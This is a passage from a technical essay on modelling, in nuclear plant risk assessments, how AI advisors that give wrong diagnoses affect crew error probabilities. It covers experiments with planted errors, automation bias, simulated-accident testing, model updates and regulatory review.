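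Splitting the probability avoids most of this. The part of the HEP that comes from wrong advice is w × h_w, and each factor can be estimated with a different kind of test. Engineers can estimate w by running the advisor on thousands of simulated accidents with no crew present. Crews are needed only to estimate h_w, which is large and therefore takes relatively few trials to measure.

If 9 of 30 crews fail when the experimenters give them wrong advice, h_w is about 0.3, with a range of roughly 0.15 to 0.49. The last column shows what this means for an advisor with w = 0.01 and h_r = 0.001.

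| Crews given wrong advice | Failures | 95% interval for h_w | Resulting HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.07 to 0.65 | 0.0017 to 0.0075 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.0025 to 0.0059 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.0031 to 0.0050 |

With 30 crews, the human error probability is uncertain by a factor of about 2.4, which is good by the standards of HRA. Increasing the number of crews to 100 doesn't reduce the uncertainty much.

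Planting errors in the advice makes these experiments practical. If experimenters waited for an advisor that is wrong 1% of the time (w = 0.01) to make its own errors, they would need about 3,000 crew trials to see 30 cases of wrong advice. The British screening trial had this problem even though its aid was much less reliable.

The split does not make h_r easier to estimate. If thirty crews all succeed with right advice, the 3/n rule shows only that h_r is below about 0.1, and lowering that limit takes more crews. An analyst could get h_r from an existing HRA method, as for any other HEP, or assume that right advice never makes a crew worse, so that h_r is at most h_0. That assumption is plausible but worth checking, because Alberdi's readers did slightly worse even on correctly marked cancers.

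Pesapane's 180 readings came from six people. Readings by one person resemble each other, so they give less information than 180 independent trials would. For the same reason, an analyst learns more from testing thirty crews once each than from testing six crews five times each.

The other option is to follow each crew through every action that relies on the advice. The earlier two-action example used h_w squared as the probability that a misled crew fails both actions. With an h_w between 0.15 and 0.49, the square lies between 0.02 and 0.24. Squaring also assumes that a crew that falls for wrong advice at the diagnosis is no more likely than other misled crews to fall for it at the isolation, which is hard to believe. If the experimenters let the scenario continue and find that 6 of the 30 crews fail both actions, the estimate is 0.2, with an interval of about 0.08 to 0.39. This estimate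 doesn't need that assumption, and it is more than twice the 0.09 that squaring 0.3 would give.

### Would crews behave the same way in the plant?

One objection to these experiments is that planted errors are far too common, since people learn to doubt a tool that is wrong 30% of the time. Skitka's students believed that their aid was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time, and those who thought it gave more bad instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Experimenters know about this problem and compromise. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of medical emergencies, set the simulated AI's accuracy at 75% to get enough wrong recommendations without losing the participants' trust.

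People also miss more targets in a search as the targets become rarer, according to Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Because of both effects, a crew in a real plant that has had years of good advice would probably fail more often than the experiment suggests.

Experimenters can reduce the bias. Alberdi and colleagues kept the number of correctly marked cancers and the number of false marks close to those in the earlier trial so that readers wouldn't notice the change. This seems to have worked on some readers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the aid had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before. For a control room, the cleanest design gives each crew a long run of correct advice and then one deliberate error. Each crew can provide only one data point, and one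 plant has only a few crews, so several plants with the same advisor would have to take part.

Since h_w cannot exceed 1, a measured value of 0.3 can be too low by at most a factor of 3.3, however much the crew's behavior changes after years of trusting the advisor. If the worst case is acceptable, the analyst can set h_w to 1 instead of arguing for a lower value. In the example above, that would give an HEP of 0.011, about the same as the h_0 of 0.01, so an advisor with a w of 0.01 would provide no benefit.

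Trust also changes after installation. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which people come to accept a highly reliable system's outputs with little scrutiny because errors are so rare, and notes that familiarity can build over months or years, while experiments usually last one session. A single measurement of h_w therefore reflects an early and probably cautious period. Operators return to simulators for regular training, though, so a plant could slip one wrong recommendation into those sessions and track the failure rate over the years. Stein reports from aviation that training reduces the bias most when people experience actual failures of the automation, rather than just being warned about them. The sessions would therefore lower the crews' h_w as well as measure it, so the measured value would apply as long as the plant continues them.

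Asking operators what they would do is no substitute for observing them. In cockpit simulations that Stein cites, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying they wouldn't.

I think the hardest objection is that the numbers don't travel.

In the evidence above, h_w ranges from 0.36 to 0.80, and all the tasks involve looking at medical images. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with 1,592 members of the public, who switched to wrong advice from a decision-support system in only 9% of trials. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. But the analysis covered easier rounds, in which people could see the correct answer for themselves. A crew is in roughly that position only while its radiation monitors are working.

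The benefit of an aid travels even less well than h_w. When h_0 is the same for both kinds of case, an advisor helps only if

w < (h_0 − h_r) / (h_w − h_r)

In the clinical experiment that Stein describes, accurate AI raised accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. With those effects, the AI would do more good than harm if it were biased in fewer than about 20% to 28% of cases. The limit is 3% for a crew whose error probability is 0.01 without advice (h_0), 0.001 with right advice (h_r) and 0.3 with wrong advice (h_w), because the crew makes few errors that the advisor could correct.

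*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, is similarly cautious about applying Dratsch's figures to ordinary practice, even within radiology, because the radiologists in that experiment were responding to a simulated product. Results from other professions can reasonably be used to learn what kinds of advice mislead people and which remedies are worth testing, but the value itself should come from operators. The NRC has shown a cheaper way to obtain it. It ran three large experiments on control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. The same approach would suit studies of wrong advice, with novices used to compare many designs and operators to set the value.

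### Can human and AI error rates be multiplied?

All of this would be unnecessary if people and AI failed independently. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, comes close to claiming that they do. The paper responds to a benchmark that rated AI models unsafe for laboratories because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues against judging the AI alone, because a hazard gets through only when both the researcher and the AI miss it. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, Radpour calculates that 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% get through. For a tired researcher who spots half, the figure is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%.

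An imperfect checker can be valuable, and what matters is how the pair performs. But the multiplication is the "parallel detection" model, minus its classification step, that Strigini and colleagues gave up in 2003. It assumes that the two miss hazards independently, that the person accepts every correct warning, and that the person never drops a correct suspicion because the AI is silent. The earlier equation for overlapping errors shows how the 6% changes when each assumption fails on its own. In that equation, J covers shared errors, r accepted corrections, and q resistance to wrong advice.

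| Assumption relaxed | J | r | q | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Person accepts half of the corrections | 0.06 | 0.5 | 1 | 13% |
| Person also gives up one correct judgement in ten | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 15% |
| Errors also overlap twice as much | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Person gives up about one correct judgement in three | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 22% |

The values of r and q are within the ranges for the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' study. By the last row, the researcher would do better without the AI.

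Radpour acknowledges that the gain depends on whether people act on the AI's prompts, and calls uncritical deference, which makes human and AI errors correlated, "the most dangerous regime". Radpour then asserts, without offering any measurement, that an AI in an advisory or auditing role makes errors that are largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention.

People are more likely to miss something when the aid misses it too, for two reasons. First, some cases are hard for both. In Alberdi's study, readers working without the aid missed 10% of the cancers it had found and 43% of those it had missed. Second, people defer to the aid. In Skitka's study, students working without the aid missed only 3% of the events it failed to flag, but students working with it missed 41%. That correlation came from using the aid, so testing the students and the software separately would not have revealed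 it.

Alberdi's data also allow a direct test of multiplying the two miss rates. Unaided readers missed 32% of the cancers and the aid missed 67%, so multiplying predicts that readers using the aid would miss 21%. They actually missed about 47%, which is more than twice the prediction. The size of that error is specific to this experiment, because the set was deliberately full of the aid's failures and the two groups of readers were not matched.

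Radpour backs the argument with a clinical study in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If the combined error rate were the human error rate multiplied by the AI's, this result would imply an AI that was wrong 55% of the time. An AI that was wrong 30% of the time would have brought errors down to about 7%.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, found that, on average, people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Multiplying the error probabilities of the person and the AI would imply that the combination always beats both.

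Radpour's table shows the largest gain, 35 percentage points, for the tired researcher, but this is also the case where it is least believable that the person and the AI fail independently. Someone too tired to spot hazards is probably too tired to check the AI. If that person accepts nine in ten correct warnings but drops half of their own correct suspicions when the AI is silent, they miss 26% of hazards, not the 15% that independence would give. That would still be about half of what they'd miss alone, so the AI is worth having, but a risk model that multiplied the two failure probabilities would understate the chance of a miss by more than 40%.

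## Where does the probability of wrong advice come from?

Splitting the HEP into w and h_w makes crew trials feasible, but someone then has to supply a value for w. The need for that value is the strongest practical objection to the separate-event representation. Plants have failure records for valves and pumps, and HRA has default error rates for people, but no comparable data exist for AI diagnoses, so a sceptical analyst could say that an invented w is no better than an invented multiplier.

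Developers don't always provide the probability of wrong advice, w. The control-room agent in *NuHF Claw* uses a neural network to diagnose the initiating event from 33 plant parameters. The paper gives no error rate. It describes one event that the network identified correctly, in which a generator disconnected from a bus bar. From one correct diagnosis, we can conclude only that w is at most 0.95, at 95% confidence.

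### Accurate on which accidents?

Average accuracy doesn't supply w either, because w has to describe the accident being modelled. Suppose a supplier tests an advisor on a large set of plant events and reports that it is right 99% of the time. These invented numbers are consistent with that claim:

| Situation | Share of test cases | Advisor wrong | Contribution to overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
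| Routine disturbances | 95% | 0.6% | 0.57% |
| Tube rupture, instruments working | 4% | 2% | 0.08% |
| Tube rupture, radiation monitor failed | 1% | 35% | 0.35% |
| All cases | 100% | | 1.00% |

Routine disturbances are irrelevant to the crew's failure to isolate a ruptured generator. If the monitor has failed in 0.5% of real ruptures, the probability of wrong advice, w, is 0.995 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 0.35 ≈ 0.022, about twice the advertised error rate. In accident sequences that include the failed monitor, w is 0.35. If the crew's probability of failure is 0.001 with right advice (h_r) and 0.3 with wrong advice (h_w), the HEP is 0.004 for the advertised w, 0.0075 for tube ruptures in general, and 0.11 when the monitor has failed.

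A PRA contains many sequences like the last one, because a plant usually gets close to core damage only after several things have failed. A test set of typical events contains few such sequences, and a supplier could raise the 99% just by adding routine cases.

Errors also tend to concentrate in cases unlike the training data. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) tested a model that predicts how a nuclear accident will develop. Over 1,100 test scenarios, errors tended to be larger in those further from the training data. The model predicts plant conditions and doesn't name a diagnosis, but the pattern is a good reason to estimate w separately for each kind of accident.

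### Testing on simulated accidents

Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem with ordinary software. In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) studied a digital system that shuts down a research reactor in Idaho when conditions in one of its experimental loops become abnormal. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures aren't random in the way a pump's are. It fails whenever its inputs trigger a fixed defect, so the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. The same protection system could therefore have different failure probabilities in a loss-of-coolant accident and a tube rupture, because each exercises different parts of its logic.

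Their method takes the test cases from the PRA:

1. List the combinations of failures that would call on the system. They used the 200 most frequent.
2. Draw 10,000 cases from the list, in proportion to how often each combination occurs.
3. Fill in details that the PRA leaves out, such as how long a closing valve takes (anywhere from 15 to 45 seconds).
4. Simulate the physics of each case and feed the resulting signals to the real system.
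5. Count the cases in which the system does not send a shutdown signal in time.

The system had no failures in 10,000 tests. If we assume that every failure probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely before testing, the average estimate after n tests without a failure is 1/(n + 2), or about 10⁻⁴ here.

An analyst could test an advisor the same way, varying the size of the rupture, the generator it occurs in, the reactor's power and whatever else has failed. If the true w were 0.01, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 errors and narrow the estimate of w to between roughly 0.008 and 0.012. Only about 50 of those runs would have a failed radiation monitor, though, so it makes more sense to test those cases separately, with perhaps 1,000 runs, and then weight the result by how often they really occur.

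Scoring an advisor is harder than scoring a shutdown signal, which either arrives in time or doesn't. An advisor might list the right accident second. The analyst can count that answer as right or wrong, but the crew trials that measure h_w have to use the same rule, or the product of w and h_w is meaningless.

Tests of an advisor also have to include noisy and failed sensors, which are among the conditions most likely to cause errors. In their first run, Chu and colleagues added artificial noise to the signals to imitate inaccurate sensors, and 964 shutdown signals came early and 27 late. For the second run, they calibrated the test equipment better and dropped the noise, reasoning that the equipment was already inaccurate enough. Sixteen signals then came early and 45 late, which they traced to the input and output hardware. Dropping the noise is reasonable when the system being tested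 compares a reading with a threshold.

Simulated accidents also can't show how an advisor performs when the plant behaves differently from the simulator, particularly if its developers trained it on the same simulator. Chu and colleagues list the realism of the physics model among the method's limitations and say its effect is hard to quantify.

### Failed sensors and unfamiliar accidents

Suppose a sensor fails in 0.5% of ruptures, and the advisor then errs 40% of the time, the rate Choi and Lee measured for a faulty radiation sensor. These failures add 0.002 to w, even if the advisor never errs when its sensors work. Better detection of faulty sensors can reduce this contribution, but better training on healthy signals can't.

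Some systems check their inputs. The 2025 paper *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* describes how GPT-4o, advising on a reactor testbed, flagged inconsistent readings such as negative flow rates. The validation covered one scenario, a start-up from idle, so it shows that a language model can catch a bad reading but not how often it misses one. A frozen sensor showing a plausible value would be much harder to catch than a negative flow.

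In *OperAItor* (2026), a system for chemical plants, a language model ranks possible faults but may name only those in a catalogue. It must also list the evidence for and against each one and suggest checks an operator could make. The catalogue prevents the model from inventing faults, but if the real fault in an unfamiliar accident isn't in it, every fault the model can name is wrong. In that case w is 1 unless the advisor can decline to answer.

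An advisor can decline to answer if it detects that a case is unfamiliar. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) measured how often four trained models marked unfamiliar data as untrustworthy. Under strong noise, two of them flagged 80% to 100% of it in most scenarios, and the other two flagged 60% to 80%. If such a check withheld 80% of the answers in the invented example's ruptures with a failed monitor, wrong advice would reach the crew in 7% of those accidents instead of 35%, and the crew would get no advice in 80%. The analyst would then need the HEP for missing advice as well as h_w.

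### Trained classifiers and language models

If nobody changes a trained classifier, a test result from January still applies in June. A language model's answer can depend on the crew's wording, how the software formats the plant data, and which version is running.

In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven recent language models on 150 simulated runs of a chemical plant. Each run was either normal or had one of five faults. The models diagnosed each run first on their own and then with a conventional classifier's answer. Kim also repeated each original prompt unchanged, because a model's answer can change even without new information.

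| Source of the diagnosis | Wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 35.3% |
| Classifier alone | 16.7% |
| Language models given the classifier's answer | 22.6% |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh both sources | 23.9% |
| The same, with the model's own earlier answer added | 27.8% |

The language models did better with the classifier's help, but still worse than the classifier alone. An analyst who tested only the classifier, then installed it behind a language model that reports to the crew, would understate w by about a quarter, so the test has to cover the whole advisor, including the prompt.

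The models also failed in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the classifier's correction 97% of the time when its own diagnosis was wrong and the classifier's was right, but it kept only a quarter of its own correct diagnoses when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct diagnoses and adopted none of the corrections. Two advisors built on the same classifier could therefore give wrong advice in different accidents.

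These percentages aren't estimates of w for a reactor. Kim deliberately chose a classifier that made enough errors to study, and the main test ran the models at a low reasoning setting. A higher setting raised the unaided accuracy of four models by about five points. The test also left out failed sensors and faults outside the list.

The choice of model can matter far more than the choice of prompt. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026), language models diagnosed a simulated fault in an underwater vehicle. GPT-5.5 put the true cause among its top three in 85% to 90% of trials, while a small open model did so in 10% to 28%. Three versions of the prompt produced no detectable difference at this sample size. The format of the data also matters. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) got the best results with summary statistics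 rather than raw sensor readings.

### What an update does to the estimate

An estimate of w applies only to the version of the advisor it was made for. In the invented example above, suppose an update halves the errors on routine disturbances but raises the error rate with a failed radiation monitor from 35% to 45%. Overall accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.2%, so the supplier can truthfully advertise an improvement, but the advisor has become worse in the accident where the crew most needs it.

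A design choice that suits one version of a model also may not suit the next. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave an open language model past papers from the fundamentals exam for US reactor operators. It answered 52% correctly at first, and 80% after extra training and with access to reference handbooks. With the handbooks but before the training, it did better when the software divided them by section (64.6% against 62.3%). After the training, it did better with fixed-length pieces (79.8% against 77.6%). The gaps are about two points on 697 questions, so the reversal is only suggestive, but a designer who chose by testing the old version would have picked the worse option for the new one.

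The exam score is not a substitute for w. The exam papers have no questions on emergency operating procedures, and human candidates must also pass a site-specific exam and an operating test. The 80% pass mark does not imply that licensed operators mishandle one accident in five.

Rerunning the simulated accidents after each update takes only computer time. A shortened check gives much weaker evidence. If the advisor makes no errors in 300 accidents, the 3/n rule implies only that w is below about 0.01. The developers also must not train on the test accidents or near copies of them. Hwang and colleagues removed 711 practice questions from the training material because they matched exam questions, but they acknowledge that reworded versions remained.

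Retesting has a precedent. In 1981 the NRC set criteria for the computer systems that collect plant data in an emergency, and required static and dynamic tests of every software change made after a system was in operation. A plant can follow that rule for an AI advisor only if it knows when the advisor changes, which is easier when the model runs on the plant's own computers than when a supplier runs it remotely.

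### Operating records, judgement and ranges

Plant records can't yet supply w, the probability of wrong advice. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reviewed an industry database covering 1997 to 2023 and found 636 events that probably involved digital equipment. Sixteen affected operator aid computers and 21 affected safety parameter displays, which summarise the plant's condition for the crew. The records do not consistently include how many devices were in use or how often operators relied on them, so nobody can turn the counts into probabilities. A wrong diagnosis that the crew ignored might also never have been reported.

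Radiation monitoring was the most frequently affected system, with 171 events. Liu and colleagues warn that frequency doesn't equal risk significance, but an advisor that uses a radiation reading to tell tube ruptures from ordinary leaks depends on this equipment.

They also distinguish the failure of redundant digital components from a single digital failure that affects several functions or operator actions. They recommend modelling the second kind explicitly in the PRA, and an advisor that misleads a crew through several actions fits that kind. Redundancy offers little protection here, because three screens running the same advisor would not give the crew independent opinions. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) developed a way to analyse common-cause software failure from limited data and applied it to a highly redundant reactor trip system.

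When records are scarce, analysts use expert judgement, which works best when tests can correct it. Suppose one expert puts the probability of wrong advice at 0.02 and another at 0.1, and the analyst gives each opinion the weight of 50 tests. The advisor then gives wrong advice in 8 of 1,000 simulated accidents. The first expert's estimate becomes (1 + 8)/(50 + 1,000) ≈ 0.009 and the second's (5 + 8)/(50 + 1,000) ≈ 0.012, so they now differ by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 5. Analysts still need judgement for what the tests can't measure, such as how far the simulator differs from the plant.

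The analyst may not need a precise w. With h_r at 0.001 and h_w at 0.3, a w between 0.003 and 0.03 gives an HEP between 0.0019 and 0.01. If the unaided crew's HEP is 0.01, the advisor does not raise the HEP for that single action anywhere in the range, even though w varies tenfold. If nobody can defend even a range, the analyst can use a cautious screening value.

### Must an advisor be wrong only once in a million times?

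According to Bye, AI engineers may talk about correct answers 94% of the time, which is good enough for some applications, but nuclear process control requires failure rates around one in a million. If w had to meet the nuclear standard, almost no advisor could qualify, and 10,000 simulated accidents would be far too few to show that one did.

The stricter figure suits equipment that acts without a person. Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, cites a requirement that the reactor scram, the emergency shutdown, fail in fewer than one in 100,000 demands. If the scram fails, the reactor keeps running. If an advisor fails, the crew can still isolate the right generator, so only w × h_w counts against the plant. The crew also makes mistakes when the advice is right, which limits what a more reliable advisor can achieve:

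| w | HEP if h_r = 0.001 and h_w = 0.3 | Share of failures from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (Bye's 94%) | 0.019 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.0040 | 75% |
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 23% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00103 | 3% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00100 | 0.03% |

An advisor that is right 94% of the time nearly doubles the human error probability (HEP) of a crew that would fail once in 100 attempts without it. But reducing the probability of wrong advice, w, from one in 10,000 to one in a million has almost no effect on the HEP.

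The limit is stricter when several actions depend on the same advice. For this advisor, the earlier limit of 0.03 applies to a single action. In the two-action example it falls to about 0.001, assuming that an unaided crew's two errors are independent. If those errors are dependent, the limit is higher.

All of this assumes that the crew can work out the accident without the advisor. The 1981 NRC criteria take a similar approach to an earlier operator aid, the safety parameter display. They set a goal that the display be out of service no more than 1% of the time, and exempt it as a whole from the strict electrical standard for safety equipment. But they let a plant run without the display only if operators can judge the plant's safety from the control board. The 1% goal can't serve as a target for w, because operators can see that a display has failed but may not notice that advice is wrong.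 The control board condition does apply to an advisor. If a plant removed the gauges that let a crew check the advisor, h_w would approach 1, and the advisor would in effect be an automatic system whose actions the crew carries out.

### The same number inside the multiplier

An analyst who avoids w by treating the advisor as an interface condition still makes a claim about it. If M is the multiplier on the unaided HEP, then M·h_0 has to equal the average of h_r and h_w, weighted by how often the advice is right or wrong. Solving for w gives

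w = (M·h_0 − h_r) / (h_w − h_r)

With h_0 at 0.01 and the same h_r and h_w as before, each SPAR-H rating for diagnosis implies a particular error rate:

| Rating | Multiplier | Implied w |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity: obvious diagnosis | 0.1 | 0 |
| Interface: good | 0.5 | 1.3% |
| Work processes: good | 0.8 | 2.3% |
| Nominal, or insufficient information | 1 | 3.0% |
| Interface: poor | 10 | 33% |

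An analyst who rates the interface "good" is implicitly claiming that the advisor will be wrong in about one tube rupture in 75, whether or not anyone has tested it. Crediting the advisor with an "obvious diagnosis" implies that it is never wrong. The implied w depends on h_r and h_w, but an analyst who enters only the multiplier states none of the three, so a reviewer can't check them.

A multiplier measured directly in a simulator still depends on w, the probability of wrong advice. If the advisor gave wrong advice in 2 of 200 trials, the measured multiplier is for a w of 0.01, and it applies to the plant only in accidents where the advisor is wrong about that often.

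## Which representation can be defended in a safety review?

An analyst's HEP is of little use until a reviewer accepts it. In the United States, industry peer reviewers and NRC staff judge a plant's PRA against a standard that ASME (2024) revises every few years. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, from 2005, supplements the part of the standard on human error. NRC staff saw a need for it because the standard specified what analysts should cover but not how, so two competent analysts could both comply with it and get different answers. The guide predates AI advisors and is a reference rather than a set of requirements, but it indicates what a reviewer is likely to ask.

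### What reviewers ask of a human error probability

Under the NRC's documentation test, a knowledgeable reviewer with the same methods, data and judgements should be able to reproduce the result, at least roughly. An analyst who enters a multiplier of 0.4 for an advisor without recording w, h_r and h_w only partly meets this test, because a reviewer can repeat the multiplication but cannot work out why the multiplier is 0.4.

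Reviewers also look for dependence between human failures. The NRC tells analysts to search for actions that share a crew, a cue, a procedure or an interpretation of the accident, and a wrong diagnosis on a screen can link actions in most of these ways. The NRC also suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about 1 in 100,000, because rare shared causes, even a heart attack, are hard to rule out. That minimum would not catch the error in the earlier two-action example, where multiplying the averages gave 1.6 in 100,000, which is above the minimum but 57 times too low.

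Analysts have to give a source for each number, or justify it if it is a judgement. Data are scarce throughout HRA, not only for AI advisors. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, reports that many conventional methods lack a strong data basis, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. A reviewer can accept a judged value of w if the analyst labels it as a judgement and defends it.

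Finally, reviewers want to know how much the answer moves. The NRC's main guidance on this is by Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. An early NRC draft of it separates three kinds of uncertainty that come from lack of knowledge: in the parameters, in the choice of model, and in what the model leaves out. All three apply to an advisor:

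- **Parameters.** If w lies between 0.003 and 0.03 and h_w between 0.15 and 0.49, with h_r at 0.001, the HEP lies between 0.0014 and 0.016. The top of that range is worse than the unaided crew's 0.01, so the advisor probably helps but the evidence does not rule out harm.
- **Model.** The analyst can run the averaged model and the event model side by side and report both results.
- **Completeness.** The advisor may fail in a way that nobody listed, such as correcting its diagnosis after the crew has stopped reading.

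### An equation the NRC already uses

The NRC works through a case with the same structure as wrong advice, in which distracting alarms and minor failures accompany half of the accidents of some type. The crew's HEP is P₀ without these distractions and P₁ with them, perhaps a factor of 10 apart, so the overall HEP is 0.5·P₀ + 0.5·P₁. Replacing the distractions with wrong advice, the second 0.5 with w and the first with 1 − w gives the separate-event equation.

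The NRC prefers that analysts model such random conditions explicitly, but it accepts that this often makes a PRA too large to handle. In that case, an analyst may enter the average, with an uncertainty range that reflects both conditions. A reviewer who follows the guide could therefore accept an averaged factor for an advisor if the analyst shows what went into the average.

The guide is stricter about merging several crew tasks into one human failure event. Analysts may merge them only if much the same PSFs affect all the tasks (or a single cautious value covers them) and the merger does not hide a link to another action in the model. The NRC was writing about tasks, but I think the same reasoning applies to states of advice. Right and wrong advice put a crew in very different conditions, and a wrong diagnosis links isolating the generator to cooling the plant.

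Isolating a healthy generator on bad advice is an error of commission. PRAs seldom modelled these errors explicitly in 2005, and the NRC recommended that future ones try. At a minimum, it wanted anyone reviewing a plant change to look for harmful actions that operators might take based on one indication, with no redundant way to check the plant's true state. An advisor creates this situation if crews would close valves on its advice alone. The NRC also noted that one faulty transmitter can feed several displays, so a gauge that shares the advisor's sensor is not a redundant check.

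### How far established methods differ from each other and from crews

A reviewer should not require an advisor model to be more precise than ordinary HRA. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarizes the Halden comparison, in which thirteen teams of analysts produced fourteen sets of predictions. Even after the study's assessors set aside the highest and lowest estimates for each event, the HEPs differed by a factor of up to 100 for a single tube-rupture event and by a factor of a little over 10 for a total loss of feedwater.

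The comparison with real crews was most informative for the hardest events. In the rupture with failed radiation indications, 7 of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the damaged generator in time, a higher failure rate than many of the methods had predicted. Some analysis teams had described the difficulty correctly but did not account for it in their predicted failure rates.

No method was consistently conservative or consistently optimistic. The NRC concludes that analysts should not assume a simple method such as SPAR-H gives a conservative bound. An analyst short of data might still apply SPAR-H to the advisor and describe the result as a safe upper limit. Setting h_w to 1 does give an upper limit for a given w and h_r.

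In the study, reviewers could easily follow SPAR-H's arithmetic, but whether they could follow the reasons for the ratings depended on how well the analysts had documented them. With methods built around stories of how a crew might fail, such as ATHEANA, reviewers could follow the story but not how it was converted into a probability. Reviewers of an advisor model need to be able to follow both the reasoning and the calculation, and the separate-event equation at least gives each part of the story its own number.

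The loss-of-feedwater scenario comes close to a natural experiment on misleading information. Two of the three steam generator level readings had failed, which hid the cue to start "bleed and feed," an emergency way of cooling the core by injecting water and releasing it through relief valves. Seven of the ten crews with usable data started it only after the generators had boiled dry, but before the core was damaged.

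Most analysts had used THERP's dependence formulas for that second chance, and their HEPs were too pessimistic. The NRC suggests weighing the carry-over from a first failure against new information from the plant. No failures among seven crews would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 35%, but it would still be a mistake to assume that a misled crew stays misled.

An analyst can allow for this and still keep the event. Suppose a crew that follows wrong advice has a 0.3 probability of failing the first of two actions but only a 0.1 probability of failing the second, because by then the plant is visibly getting worse. With w at 0.01 and h_r at 0.001, both actions fail about 3 times in 10,000. That is a third of the earlier figure of 9 in 10,000, but still 38 times the product of the two averaged HEPs.

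### What regulators have said about AI advice

Regulators have begun to discuss AI in control rooms. Bye reports that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has run a "sandbox" exercise in which regulators discuss the use of AI, and that a session at the NRC's Regulatory Information Conference in March 2026 put forward the idea that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries." Bye disagrees with this idea and thinks the industry should define the boundaries first, then set requirements for the technology in each one according to the risk.

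Conference sessions and sandboxes do not set numerical targets for applicants, so the general rules for PRA still apply. Under the current NRC guide on PRA acceptability, staff may review novel methods in more depth. A plant that introduces an AI advisor should expect this closer review whichever representation it chooses.

The NRC also reviews the design of control-room displays, and *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines (NUREG-0700, Revision 4)* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) provides the latest guidelines for these reviews. A good result from a design review supports a PSF rating for the display, but it is not evidence about w, because a clear and legible screen can still name the wrong generator.

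Bye raises the possibility of resting the safety claim on conventional systems and not on the AI. For an advisor, that could mean taking no credit for its help, and an analyst might think that this allows the advisor to drop out of the PRA. It doesn't. If the crew does no better with right advice than with none, so that h_r equals the unaided 0.01, and w and h_w are still 0.01 and 0.3, the HEP is

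0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0129

which is 29% worse than having no advisor. With h_w set to 1, the HEP nearly doubles. A "nominal" rating looks modest, but it assumes that the advisor's help fully makes up for its harm.

### How the four representations compare

The scores below are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Representation | Traceable causes | Dependence | Data or justified judgement | Sensitivity |
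|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface condition | Partial: easy arithmetic, but w, h_r and h_w stay hidden | Weak: the analyst has to guess a dependence level afterwards | Partial: trials can measure the multiplier, but the published ones were not set with AI in mind | Weak: the analyst can vary only the multiplier |
| Separate event | Strong: each cause has its own number | Strong: one event can feed every action that relies on the advice | Partial: simulated accidents can supply w, but h_w needs crews and planted errors | Strong: the analyst can vary w, h_r and h_w separately |
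| Crew member | Partial: detailed on how people dismiss or defer to a message, poor on why the advisor was wrong | Partial: the dependence levels describe pairs of people | Weak: no database covers crews' responses to an AI colleague | Partial: many inputs to vary, few of them measured |
| Joint system | Partial: good at finding causes, which a single joint probability then hides | Partial: task lists reveal shared sensors, but a single number does not | Weak: direct measurement takes thousands of trials | Weak: one number to vary |

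The separate-event model is the easiest to defend. Its data are only partly adequate, but a reviewer can see the gaps and ask for more simulated accidents or more crews. The other two forms of the "advisor can fail" view still help work out what goes into the model. An analyst can use a crew model to break down h_w, and a task analysis to find states of the advice that "right" and "wrong" do not cover.

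The table omits the work each model requires, which is much less for the interface-condition model. Analysts need a way to decide which human failure events justify the extra work of a separate event.

### A screening rule

The HEP is h_r + w·(h_w − h_r). Since h_w cannot exceed 1, the HEP cannot exceed h_r + w. An analyst can use this limit without knowing how crews respond to wrong advice. In the running example (w = 0.01, h_r = 0.001), the limit is 0.011.

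A PSF alone is enough if both of these conditions hold:

1. The extra failures from wrong advice, w·(h_w − h_r), are small beside h_r.
2. No other action or recovery in the same accident relies on the same advice.

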